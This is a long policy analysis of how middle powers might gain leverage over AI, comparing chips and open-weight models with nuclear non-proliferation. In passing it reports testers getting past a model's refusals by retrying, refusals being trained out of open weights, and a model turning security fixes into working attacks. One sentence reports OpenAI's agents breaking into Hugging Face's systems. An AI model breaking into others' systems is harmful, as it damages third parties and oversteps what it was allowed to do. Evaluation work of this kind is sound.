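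Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would. A second text, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, goes further on protection by committing its signatories to jointly safeguard "sensitive technologies", including the software, materials and knowledge behind AI supply chains. They also resolved to set up working groups, whose proposed subjects include supply-chain cooperation and the security of AI.

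The declaration, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), does not promise suppliers any chips or models. Its preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", which is vaguer than Spaak's clause on equitable terms. Belgium at least had a contract that specified quantities. A Japanese official could cite the declaration when asking for early access to an American model, but the American government could refuse without violating it.

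Only ten countries signed in San Francisco, and Taiwan and the Netherlands, the two most important locations in the chip chain, were not among them. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) had listed the Netherlands as a member in June. Neither government's reasons are public, but they may involve diplomatic timing or objections to the text. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens its bargaining power even though ASML is the bottleneck. The Dutch government would probably gain more by asking for specific terms before it signs than afterwards.

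### Why a fixed amount of compute buys more each year

The compute needed for a given AI capability falls each year as developers improve the model's design, choose better training data and use hardware more efficiently. This is the main technical difference between frontier AI and a bomb.

Suppose training a model to a certain capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the same capability takes 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. After three years, the requirement falls 27-fold to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if *g* is 3, and 216-fold to about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP if *g* is 6.

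The next table shows how many chips these amounts would require for a 100-day training run if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40 per cent of its top speed.

| Years from now | Compute needed (3 times a year) | Chips | Compute needed (6 times a year) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
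| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

A government would almost certainly notice 29,000 chips and the power lines that feed them. But 130 chips would fit in 17 ordinary eight-chip servers, which a smuggler could move in a few shipments. The network in the December 2025 case handled far more chips than that.

The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb has fallen much less. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium. The Department of Energy's figure is 4 kg, and NRDC's proposed reduction would lower the IAEA's threshold to about 1 kg. Even by the lowest figure, the requirement fell sixfold in eight decades, and some of that difference reflects assumptions about the bomb-maker's skill and the size of the explosion. Inspectors can therefore use the same threshold for decades, whereas a threshold for chips would have to fall every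 year, and officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

The calculation is rough because the rates are assumptions. A country with small clusters might also benefit less than average, since some methods help only in very large training runs, and the country would need engineers who know the new methods. But the table leaves out faster chips, which would reduce the numbers further, and open-weight models, which let a country skip most of the training.

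### What compute controls can still achieve

Supporters of compute controls can reply that the table covers only today's frontier capability, which newer models will surpass. The leading developers use efficiency gains to build stronger models, and they also buy more chips. If they quadruple their training compute every year, their run three years from now will use 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 1.9 million of the same chips 100 days. Nobody is likely to smuggle that many unnoticed. By then, the country with 1,070 chips would have reached today's frontier, but it would need about 1,700 times as much compute to train the newest model.

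The same arithmetic shows how long a control delays a country. A country limited to one-tenth of the compute that a capability requires today must wait for efficiency to improve tenfold. That takes about 25 months if efficiency triples each year and about 15 months if it increases sixfold each year. With one-hundredth of the compute, the wait is twice as long. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can provide such a delay, and asks how the controlling country will use the time.

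The value of a delay depends on the danger. The Soviet Union still built a bomb after a four-year delay, and a first bomb permanently changes a state's position. For AI, two years could be enough to repair the software that a dangerous model might attack, but the repairs would have to be finished in that time because chip controls would only delay the capability. Chip controls also limit how many copies of a model a country can run, and better training methods only partly remove that limit.

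Chipmaking is more concentrated than uranium mining was at its 1959 peak, as supporters say. But in 1947 a single Congolese mine supplied about nine-tenths of American uranium, and that concentration disappeared quickly because Washington paid for other sources. Export controls give China the same incentive to pay for alternatives, and Nvidia's prices give American developers a similar incentive to design them.

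The chip supply chain is useful to middle powers mainly because frontier developers always need more of what it supplies. *Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that middle powers do not control compute, model weights or access to advanced systems. That is accurate for finished computing capacity but too pessimistic about the inputs, and the article itself advises allies to embed themselves in a superpower's supply chain until cutting them off would be too damaging.

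South Korea can therefore use its memory chips to bargain, within limits. A complete halt in sales would hurt its own companies and invite American retaliation, so few people in Washington would believe the threat. Seoul could more credibly offer priority on scarce memory or investment in new factories, both of which American developers want and South Korea can provide. In exchange, it could ask for access to each new frontier model within a fixed number of days, for as long as the supply contract runs. Belgium, by contrast, accepted a promise of equitable terms in 1944 and waited eleven years for reactor information. By then, its customers were already opening mines elsewhere.

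## Open-weight models and the non-proliferation bargain

West Germany and Japan gained influence over nuclear technology without supplying anything scarce. Both could have built a bomb, and both got better terms on inspections and civil nuclear power by agreeing not to. A middle power has much less to give up in AI, because developers, most of them Chinese, publish models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months. These models also limit how much an ally can lose when Washington withholds access.

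### What the treaty exchanged

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and puts its members in two groups. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, and every other member joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Four articles contain the main exchange:

- Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to help other states make them.
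- Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and information for it.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

The members without nuclear weapons gave up more than the nuclear-armed members, and did so sooner. Article III required them to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, while Article VI set no deadline for disarmament. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. States that could have built a bomb did better than the treaty's text suggests, because they could bargain over the details before they joined.

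### How West Germany and Japan used the delay

West Germany promised in 1954, before joining NATO, not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. The promise did not rule out other ways of getting them, such as building them abroad with a partner, and preventing this was one of the Soviet Union's main aims in the NPT talks. Soviet negotiators would not accept a US plan for a NATO fleet with multinational crews and nuclear missiles, and the United States gave it up.

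The West German government feared that foreign inspectors would learn industrial secrets, and that its reactor makers would face burdens their American and British rivals did not. Scientists at the Karlsruhe research centre proposed that inspectors measure material with instruments at a few agreed points in a plant instead of going wherever they liked, and the treaty's preamble endorses that idea. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil plants to IAEA inspection as well. West Germany signed in November 1969 but ratified only in May 1975, two years after the IAEA had agreed to work through Euratom, the European body that already inspected West German plants. Eight weeks after ratifying, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology, over American objections.

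Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970 and ratified it in June 1976. Its government wanted inspections no more intrusive than Euratom's, and its 1977 agreement with the IAEA gave it comparable terms. That year President Jimmy Carter tried to stop Japan from opening a reprocessing plant at Tokai that would handle American-supplied fuel. He wanted to discourage the use of plutonium as a fuel. Japanese officials invoked Article IV of the treaty, and in September Carter let the plant start within limits. A new agreement in 1988 gave Japan American consent to reprocess for thirty years.

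The United States was already defending both countries and would probably have continued without the treaty. The long delays before ratification are better evidence that their abstention was worth something than US protection is, because the concessions on inspection came while Washington still wanted both parliaments to approve the treaty.

The bargain depended on three conditions. First, the superpowers cared whether these states built a bomb. Second, inspectors could check the promise by accounting for uranium and plutonium. Third, either state could change its mind. Article X of the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and both countries kept the skills and materials they would need to build a bomb. Japan now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. By the IAEA's threshold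 of 8 kg per bomb, that is enough for about 5,000 bombs. The United States therefore had a lasting reason to keep Japan satisfied with its choice.

### How published weights spread

A developer that publishes a model uploads its weights to a public site, usually with a licence and the software needed to run them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a university with a one-gigabit connection can download in a little over two hours. Anyone who has the files can pass them on over a network or on a portable disk.

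To run the model, the university has to fit the weights into the memory of its AI chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 would hold the weights. Sixteen, in two ordinary servers, would also leave room to process users' questions. The university can buy these servers or rent them by the hour. It can also train the model further, for example on Finnish medical records, and publish the new version for others to copy and alter.

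The developer has no control over these copies. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model altogether. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, stresses that publishing the weights permanently ends these options. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak substitute, since whoever holds the weights can often train the refusals away. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's cyber tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. A government can order a website to delete the files, but this doesn't remove copies already downloaded.

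### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its researchers combine many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day, they measure the lag from the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, they resample the benchmark results many times, and the closed model does not count as clearly better if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

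This is a generous test. If the researchers had required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, five months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5.

There are other reasons to think that four months is too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so the comparison leaves those out. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some private tests may overstate the gap because they run open models through outside hosts that degrade them.

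For cyber tasks, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, and ten runs at the simulated 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks, but on the network attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell below a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when it was new, so the published range understates its lag. AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

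In July, open-weight models still trailed the best American models in cyber capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In a separate set of 41 tasks on flaws in the Chrome browser's software, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

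The newest general figure for how far open-weight models trail closed ones is 93 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because nobody published a better open model. Raschka takes the scores at face value and acknowledges that private models may have reached them earlier.

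Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, because Washington has restricted Chinese developers' access to rented chips in Asia and American developers have made distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one) harder. Raschka's figures did not yet show this effect in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 had at its release (95 days behind). A ministry planning for a cutoff should still assume a lag of six months for general work and more for cyber defence, since nearly every known bias in the public measures makes the lag look shorter than it is.

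### Dependence on Chinese developers

Among open-weight developers, Moonshot leads on Raschka's general measure and Z.ai leads on Epoch AI's cyber measure. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, 84 days further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither Mistral nor any other middle-power developer leads on either measure.

A Japanese bank that runs Moonshot's Kimi model on its own servers sends no data to Moonshot, and nobody in China can switch the model off. But the bank still cannot know everything Moonshot trained into the model, and it relies on Moonshot for a better version.

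The Chinese government is deciding how freely developers may publish those better models. On 8 July, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access. On 17 July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called in that speech for AI to remain secure and controllable.

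On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the list was final, which no earlier revision had required. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft thresholds for models include 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion weights and a place in the world's top ten. The compute threshold would miss many current open models, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which Epoch AI estimates took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a tenth of the threshold. The ranking threshold matters more to foreign users, because the open models they most want are the most likely to reach the top ten.

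The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of Lutnick's June directive. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could go on using Chinese models through websites and apps, while companies would face controls on transferring the underlying technology. A middle power worried about cutoffs would keep the less useful kind of access, since a developer can close an online service at any time.

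Chinese developers have kept publishing so far. A social media account linked to state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open releases, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later. But Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to attack computer systems. This mixed record fits Thorbecke's view, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, that the draft is a reminder that Beijing could stop open releases.

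### What an ally keeps in a cutoff

If Washington had cut an ally off from every American company's hosted models on 3 December, the ally could still have run Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's measure, the switch would have set it back about three months, and probably six or seven in cyber work. Open models therefore limit the damage a cutoff can do, whereas Attlee's government had no comparable substitute when the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946.

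Open-weight models are now capable enough for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that attracted wide attention in January 2025, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* argues that open-weight models may be the only realistic basis for most states' cyber defence in the near term, because American developers restrict their strongest cyber models to a few hundred approved organisations.

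Better open-weight models also weaken the threat of a cutoff. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (Leicht, 2025) argues that the leading states' influence over middle powers grows with the gap between the best closed models and those that anyone can get. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that American leverage will last only while the gap is large enough to make access valuable. An ally can more easily turn down bad terms if refusing would set it back three months rather than a year. However, open-weight models help allies only with using AI. Downloading Kimi would not let British testers examine the next Anthropic model before its release.

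### What is left to renounce

West Germany's decision not to build nuclear weapons mattered to Moscow because such weapons were not freely available. South Korea could expect little from Washington in return for giving up a national AI model that was already behind the best open-weight models. By December 2026, giving up its model would have kept a capability out of circulation only if that model was more capable than the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

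Washington would also struggle to verify a promise to stop training models. Inspectors might notice a large training run from its chips and power supply, but they would have little chance of finding a downloaded model on a ministry's disk or noticing that the ministry was retraining it on two servers.

The ability to reverse the decision fades too. Japan could stop short of a bomb for decades while its plutonium stayed usable. If South Korea closed its AI programme, its engineers would find other jobs and its last model would be obsolete within a year or two, so Washington would soon have little to fear. A promise not to publish a strong model would keep its value longer, but only until the model aged or another developer published one as good. If South Korea broke the promise, it could not recall the weights and offer the same restraint again.

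Open-weight models also reduce what a state gains by giving up its own AI programme. Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons could hope for reactors and fuel that few suppliers could provide. An ally that gives up its AI programme can already download most of the capability it would get from access to American models, so the United States can offer only the few months of progress by which its best models lead open ones.

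An ally could instead make promises about its conduct. Chicago Policy Review proposes that allies with access to better American models commit to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting and limits on transferring the technology to others. An ally might also agree to keep Chinese models out of its telephone networks, which American companies would welcome because they might become the suppliers. Washington has reasons to want such promises, and inspectors could check several of them. But they resemble the conditions in a sales contract, and any trustworthy customer can offer them, whereas in the 1960s only the very few states capable of building a bomb could offer not to build one.

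### Where the floor could give way

A few months' lag can be too long in cyber defence. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them in an update and were still exposed. In such a case, a hospital needs its update within days, and a defensive model that arrives half a year later is no use.

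AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before open models catch up. An ally without that access gets no preparation time but still faces attackers once open models catch up. If Chinese developers keep removing offensive skills from the models they publish, defenders who depend on those models may fall further behind, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Open models are therefore a poor substitute for the cyber models that Washington guards most closely, such as the Mythos series.

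Running large models on a national scale also takes many chips. Suppose one copy of the trillion-weight model on 16 chips can serve 200 people at once, and a health service has 20,000 staff using it at busy times. The service would need 100 copies on 1,600 chips, which would cost about $48 million at $30,000 each. A middle power could afford that, but it would have to buy the chips before a cutoff. Renting is riskier, because Washington could restrict rentals to an ally as it has restricted rentals to Chinese developers. Smaller models need far less hardware but fall well short of the frontier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can often run on their own machines, scores 20 on the index that Tom's Hardware cites, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 65.

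The floor that open models provide would stop rising if developers stopped publishing them. Had every developer stopped on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 458 days behind closed models a year later, even if those models improved no faster than before. A tax office already running it on its own servers could keep using it as before. If only the Chinese developers stopped, users who wanted a newer model would have to rely on American publishers such as Amazon, which started 84 days further behind. Those publishers are subject to US law. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models do not cover open ones, according to The Next Web, but the administration could extend them. A middle power can store copies of the best models and employ engineers who can improve them, but it cannot make a foreign developer publish the next one.

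## Middle powers acting as a group

States with little influence over nuclear technology on their own sometimes gained more by working together. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany built a joint enrichment business that took customers from the United States. In disarmament talks, eight states outside the main military blocs jointly pressed the superpowers to accept their principles, some of which became part of the NPT. Middle powers are now considering joint production and joint negotiation for AI.

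### Urenco and the market for enriched uranium

In 1970 American plants enriched nearly all the uranium fuel for power stations outside the communist countries. They pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which took enormous amounts of electricity. A centrifuge can do the same work with about one-fiftieth of the electricity. It spins the gas so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones, which contain the useful isotope, stay nearer the centre. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each been developing centrifuges. The Dutch and West German governments had kept their research secret since 1960 at the request of the United States, which feared the method would help other states build bombs.

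On 4 March 1970 the three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo and pooled this work in a company, Urenco. Their joint committee supervises the company and has to agree unanimously on important questions such as exports. The governments also promised not to use the shared technology to make weapons.

Urenco grew slowly. It was helped in 1974 when the United States stopped accepting new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked, which showed customers the danger of relying on one supplier. But in the early 1980s Urenco was still much smaller than Eurodif, a French-led group that used the older method. The Soviet Union was also selling to western Europe, and all three suppliers helped to end the American near-monopoly. Urenco's advantage was that its machines were cheap to run and durable, and some ran for more than 25 years without stopping. It now has about 30 per cent of the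 world's enrichment capacity. After the last of the old American plants closed in 2013, Urenco's factory in New Mexico was the only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States.

The partnership gave its members fuel and export income, but no say over the superpowers' weapons. Its unanimity rule also led to a dispute in 1978, when the Dutch parliament wanted stricter controls on fuel for Brazil while Britain and West Germany wanted to proceed with the sale. The Dutch government eventually accepted it. The worst failure was in security. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them to make material for its bomb.

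Urenco could start late and still compete because centrifuges stayed useful for decades. Its customers also had no reason to care who did the enrichment, since uranium enriched to 4 per cent is the same product whether it comes from Almelo or Tennessee.

### The eight non-aligned states

The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee began meeting in Geneva in March 1962, with five members from NATO (France left its seat empty) and five from the Soviet bloc. The other eight were Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. Diplomats called these eight non-aligned, although Brazil and Mexico had a defence treaty with the United States.

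Their first joint proposal, in April 1962, dealt with nuclear tests. The Soviet Union regarded foreign inspections as a cover for spying, and the United States would not trust a complete ban without them. The eight suggested that national monitoring stations send their data to an international commission of scientists, which a country could invite to examine a suspicious event. Both superpowers accepted this as a basis for talks. But the wording did not settle whether a country could refuse to invite the scientists, and each side read it in its own favour. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests.

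The eight had more success with the NPT. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted five principles they had drafted, including that nuclear and non-nuclear states should have balanced obligations and that the treaty should be a step towards disarmament. The superpowers' matching drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico then proposed an article obliging the nuclear states to negotiate in good faith on a list of measures, including an end to all nuclear tests and weapons manufacture. The superpowers accepted the duty to negotiate, which became Article VI, but dropped the list. Mexico also obtained an article protecting regional agreements, such as the one to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, whose negotiation it had just led.

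So the eight changed the text of the treaty far more than they changed what the superpowers did. Brazil, Burma and India were dissatisfied enough to abstain when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and India never joined.

The eight had this influence because the superpowers wanted signatures. The treaty would have achieved little if only states with no prospect of a bomb had joined, and both India and Sweden could have built one. The superpowers also wanted a large majority in the General Assembly. The eight could not have forced the superpowers to negotiate a treaty, but once the superpowers wanted one, they had to offer the other states something.

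### What a coalition could build

The *Europe 2031* report calls for a coalition of middle powers because of the leverage it would bring. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) has a more modest aim. It says no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but argues that middle powers together can preserve "meaningful technological agency", including a choice between the two countries as suppliers.

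The obvious way to imitate Urenco would be to share a frontier model. Five annual models cost $31 billion in the earlier example where costs double every year, so six countries would pay about $5.2 billion each. That is affordable, but rising costs would eventually cancel the saving. If *n* countries split the cost equally and the cost grows by a factor of *g* each year, each country's share reaches the original full cost after ln *n* ÷ ln *g* years. For six countries, that takes about two years and seven months if costs double annually, and about four years and five months if they grow by half. Urenco's partners did not face this problem, because a centrifuge that was good enough in 1980 was still earning money in 2000.

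Computing capacity is much closer to enriched uranium. A hospital can run a model in any country's data centre that is secure and fast enough. The buildings and power connections last for decades, although the chips do not. Suppose the six countries bought 29,000 chips at $30,000 each, for $870 million. Each country would pay $145 million for its chips, plus a share of the building and electricity. On the assumptions used earlier for a trillion-weight open model, those chips could serve about 360,000 people at once, which would be a useful reserve if Washington cut off access to American models.

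This plan has two weaknesses. Urenco's partners owned their technology, whereas the coalition would probably buy American-designed chips and need the US government's permission to replace them. The coalition would also have to decide in advance who gets the capacity in an emergency. If every decision needed unanimity, as at Urenco, one government could delay the others just when they all needed that capacity.

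### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of such a reserve depends on how far the models it can run lag behind the best ones. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) use the term "frontier premium" for this gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. The paper defines four scenarios by the size of the gap and the speed of progress at the frontier. "Chokepoint World" has fast progress and a large gap. The other three, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover the combinations with slower progress, a smaller gap or both.

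In Chokepoint World, huge amounts of compute produce large gains, developers stop rivals from copying their models, and the American lead over China grows. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict its best systems. The Carnegie researchers see the beginnings of this in June 2026, when the American directive stopped all foreign access less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. They advise some middle powers to find a position in the supply chain, or another form of interdependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

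They consider chokepoints valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. But in Chokepoint World, middle powers use this leverage to keep access. Persuading American firms to develop AI differently would be a much larger demand, and a supplier that can keep its access may still have no chance of achieving that.

By December 2026, open models gave a health service decent alternatives to the best American product, but they lagged further behind in cyber work. A coalition could therefore reasonably rely on shared capacity and open models for most public services, and use the chokepoints it controlled to bargain over cyber defence.

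The researchers also distinguish countries deeply embedded in the AI supply chain from those mainly exposed to its effects. This difference is a problem for any coalition, because Japan and the Netherlands control chokepoints they could use to bargain for themselves, while countries without one would be asking them to share the benefits.

### Burnham's G20 pact

Britain has chosen joint negotiation. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Burnham went further at the United Nations on 22 September, promising to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency and to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). His model was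 the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then implemented (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU*, 2026).

On 30 November, Andy Burnham named the agreement the Manchester Compact and described its four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes leaders will agree to it at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, when Trump would hand over the G20 presidency.

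Much of the plan was still undecided in early December. Enikos, summarising a Politico report based largely on anonymous sources, writes that few people knew what form the pact would take, and that Burnham's team worked on the four guardrails over the weekend before he announced them. Some officials have two stages in mind. The first would produce technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. British officials planned to promote the guardrails privately in Miami, where they expected no separate session on AI. One Labour MP called the approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted.

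A senior figure involved in the discussions compared the plan to a "coalition of the willing", which would differ from a G20 agreement. The G20 normally works by consensus, so a pact that includes the United States can contain only what Washington accepts. Willing governments could go further without the United States, but they would leave out the country where most frontier developers are based. Something similar happened in 2025, when the United States did not attend the G20 summit in Johannesburg and the leaders there adopted a declaration with passages on AI. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* presented this as a sign that other countries would act if Washington withdrew. The other countries did act, but their declaration gave American developers no new duties.

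The G20 has readily agreed on general statements about AI. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. Turobov takes this as evidence that the group has built real cooperation. Governments may also have agreed easily because the texts, such as the 2019 AI principles, were not binding.

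### Whether Washington wants signatures

In September 2026 the United States wanted other governments to endorse its own text. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported on 1 September that Washington would press members not to establish new oversight bodies. The next day, all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", which advise against creating such bodies, according to Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The principles are not binding, and leaders were to adopt them formally in Miami.

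This was the closest middle powers had come to the position of the eight non-aligned states, because a superpower needed their consent. Lutnick said that getting everyone to agree took an "enormous amount of work", so they probably bargained. They may have obtained some flexibility. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* reports that members should rely on existing rules "where appropriate" and that the text supports open and transparent technical standards. Burnham could present his first stage as an example of such standards. But these accounts describe nothing like Article VI, which at least imposed a duty on the superpowers.

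US domestic policy is closer to Burnham's guardrails than US diplomacy is. On 3 December the administration and six signatories of its voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on dates for several controls (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

| Burnham's guardrail | Nearest American measure by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | The six companies will announce by 31 December how they will monitor their models and keep them out of other systems |
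| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | The six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December |
| AI benefits the public and stays out of the wrong hands | The Carolina Principles encourage trusted adoption of AI |

American officials and companies could therefore accept much of the compact's content without changing course. The disagreement is over who checks compliance. The companies will choose their own auditors, and foreign governments have no right to see the results. In June an American official rejected a global governance framework altogether (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's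 report on Burnham's plan. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi's position.

Britain's own record makes it a less convincing leader. In 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign a statement on AI at a Paris summit. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) presents the refusal as part of a turn towards American priorities. Burnham also wants an international agreement before he introduces a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so Britain is asking other countries to endorse standards that it has not yet made compulsory for companies in London. Mexico was in a better position when it asked the superpowers to accept obligations in 1967,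 because it had already renounced nuclear weapons in a regional treaty.

### The dispute over steering frontier development

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot substantially influence how American and Chinese firms develop frontier models, and that campaigners should stop asking them to try. A developer that finds a European rule too annoying can ask the American government to help it avoid the rule. Foreign regulation works best when officials settle it before leading politicians take much notice, as happened with Europe's data protection law, but AI is now far too prominent for that. Leicht expects the United Nations to achieve nothing that a major power opposes.

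The attempt also has drawbacks, in Leicht's view. A government that confronts Washington over frontier development uses its limited leverage to seek a benefit for the whole world. American politicians then associate safety with foreign interference and become more hostile to safety efforts. Leicht wants safety experts to help middle powers defend themselves against misuse, protect their economies and adopt AI well.

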